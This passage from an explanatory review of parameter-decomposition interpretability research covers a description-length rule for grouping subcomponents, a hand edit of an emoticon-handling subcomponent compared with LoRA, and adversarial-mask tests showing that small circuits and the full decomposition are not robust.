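For the grouping step that SPD left to the researcher, Bushnaq and colleagues propose a rule based on description length, with the cost

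Σ s_i (log₂k + α r_i)

where k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens that need group i, and r_i is its number of rank-one pieces. The first term is the cost of naming the groups that a token needs, and the second is the cost of describing their contents. Merging two pieces that always work together removes one name and adds nothing to the contents. Merging two that never do means describing both whenever either one is needed. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, merging two equally common pieces pays if more than about 13% of the tokens that need one also need the other.

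The researchers found most subcomponents interpretable without this step and rarely used it. The rule applies only to subcomponents needed at the same position, so it can't connect an induction head's query with a key at an earlier token. In the runs with different starting values, complete groups matched only slightly better than single subcomponents, with a cosine of 0.32.

*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, by Mayner, tests alternatives to this kind of grouping. The write-up, shared through Goodfire, has no date or sign of peer review, and it wrongly expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition, so its results are best treated as leads. In 20 toy networks with known functions, grouping pieces by how often they are needed on the same tokens scored 0.99 at recovering the functions, while grouping them by the similarity of their output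 gradients scored −0.01, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Selecting groups by joint use also worked better on the 67-million-parameter model. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", switching everything off lowered the log-probability of "her". The groups selected by joint use recovered 99.9% of that drop, while those selected by two gradient-based methods recovered almost none. On the bracket prompts, however, the joint-use groups disrupted unrelated text far more than those from one gradient-based method, with a KL divergence about 6.2 higher. Since KL divergence is never negative, theirs must be at least that large. If a fuller study confirms this, the groups are far from separable. The experiment starts from the published decomposition and doesn't repeat VPD's main measurements, which still seem to lack independent replications.

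### Rewriting one piece by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the MLP output matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its writing direction u with a multiple of the direction that raises the logit of "o". The edited matrix is

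W − (u + αû_o)vᵀ

where v is the subcomponent's reading direction, û_o is the direction for "o" at length 1, and α sets the strength. The subtraction removes the old piece and adds the new one. The sign of the new piece is negative because this subcomponent's activity is negative on emoticons. The edited model tends to complete them as surprised faces, ":o".

For comparison, the group trained LoRA updates to make the same change with as few side effects as possible. An update trained on 10 examples changed predictions near emoticons less than the hand edit did, but changed predictions on other text more. An update trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the hand edit's side effects as similarly low, but acknowledges that a gap in performance remains.

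The group says it picked this example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. It also measured success only where the chosen subcomponent was active, so emoticons handled by the other five may not have changed. The edit mainly tests the reading direction, because writing "o" whenever that direction is active would disrupt other text if the direction responded to much besides emoticons. The experiment provides less evidence about what the subcomponent originally wrote, because the edit discards it.

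### Six pieces that are enough and 150 that matter

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance scores for this one prompt. They did this twice. The first time they used the scores directly as masks, removing every unneeded subcomponent, and the second time they used random and adversarial masks.

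| | Circuit found by simple removal | Circuit found with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with the scores as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Under random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Under adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to understand. Four pieces carry information about "princess" to the position of "lost", apparently including that the word is feminine. The other two respond to the verb and make pronouns more likely. The circuit also predicts "her" if "lady" replaces "princess". It would look like a success by the usual standards for circuits.

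Yet a four-step adversary can eliminate the prediction by adjusting the strengths of pieces outside the circuit. The six pieces can produce "her", but they cannot suppress other computations that promote different words. Both circuits also give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, because training rewarded predicting that word rather than matching the whole distribution. The larger circuit for "The prince lost" shares 95 of the 150 subcomponents, so much of the computation seems common to both prompts.

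A bracket prompt shows how ordinary ablation can make a necessary part of the model look irrelevant. After "< u , v", the model closes the angle bracket with probability 0.547. The group found a circuit of 158 subcomponents, then removed those in the attention output of layer 1. With the remaining importance scores as masks, the probability stayed close to 1, which would suggest that layer 1's attention is irrelevant. But removing the same subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015, and the adversarial test gave 0.021.

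Two other subcomponents in this circuit, in the MLP output matrices of layers 2 and 3, had a more specific role. Ablating them lowered the probability of the angle bracket to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, so the model could still predict that something needed closing, but not which kind of symbol would close it.

The group says a large share of published circuits may have the same weakness as the six-piece one, because few researchers test circuits against an adversary. These include circuits found by learning one set of masks for a task, as Ahmad's group did with singular directions.

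### How much robustness separability requires

VPD's decomposition fails a long adversarial test. The test used 128 passages of 512 tokens and let the adversary choose strengths for everything the importance function had marked as unneeded.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 is already substantial, equal to the divergence when the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered one gives them 95% and 5%. The altered model could still produce partly sensible text. A divergence of 40.2 is far worse than having no information, since a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The altered model must therefore be giving almost no probability to some tokens that are likely under the original. Taken literally,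 the condition that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination is false for this decomposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network that computes in superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little noise, which is harmless because it mostly cancels. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add 1 or −1 at random to some quantity. Their sum is typically about 100 in magnitude. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, the sum rises to about 5,000. Such a network would fail the test even if the 10,000 circuits were exactly the right way to divide it.

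They propose instead that the decomposition should survive the removals researchers would actually make, on the inputs those researchers care about. For example, someone might remove everything needed only for biology and expect the model to behave normally on other subjects. That choice would be very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input. They therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for every passage in an evaluation batch, so that it has to find systematic defects instead of fitting the noise on one passage.

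The argument is sound for the toy network, but it doesn't explain the measured failure, because the figures in the table already include this restriction. If the noise varied independently from passage to passage, strengths that made it add up on one passage would mostly fail to do so on the other 127. A divergence of 40.2 averaged over the whole batch therefore suggests a more systematic cause. The group lists the result as a limitation and expects that much greater robustness is possible.

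Some of the failure may come from parts of the decomposition that researchers don't interpret. The adversary can also change the roughly 29,000 subcomponents that are hardly ever needed and the small remainders that make the subcomponents add up exactly to the weights. It can also separate two subcomponents that belong to one function and should be removed only together. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributes. Repeating the search with the rarely needed subcomponents and the remainders fixed would help locate the source of the failure.

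The practical standard also remains largely untested. Random masks raise the loss by only 0.13, so most combinations of removed pieces do limited damage, but researchers usually remove everything outside a proposed circuit or everything associated with a subject. A direct test would remove the biology pieces and measure the KL divergence on text about other subjects, or combine the pieces needed for two prompts and check that the model still produces both outputs. The group describes both cases but reports neither test, and says it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single prompts to add up to an explanation of the whole model.
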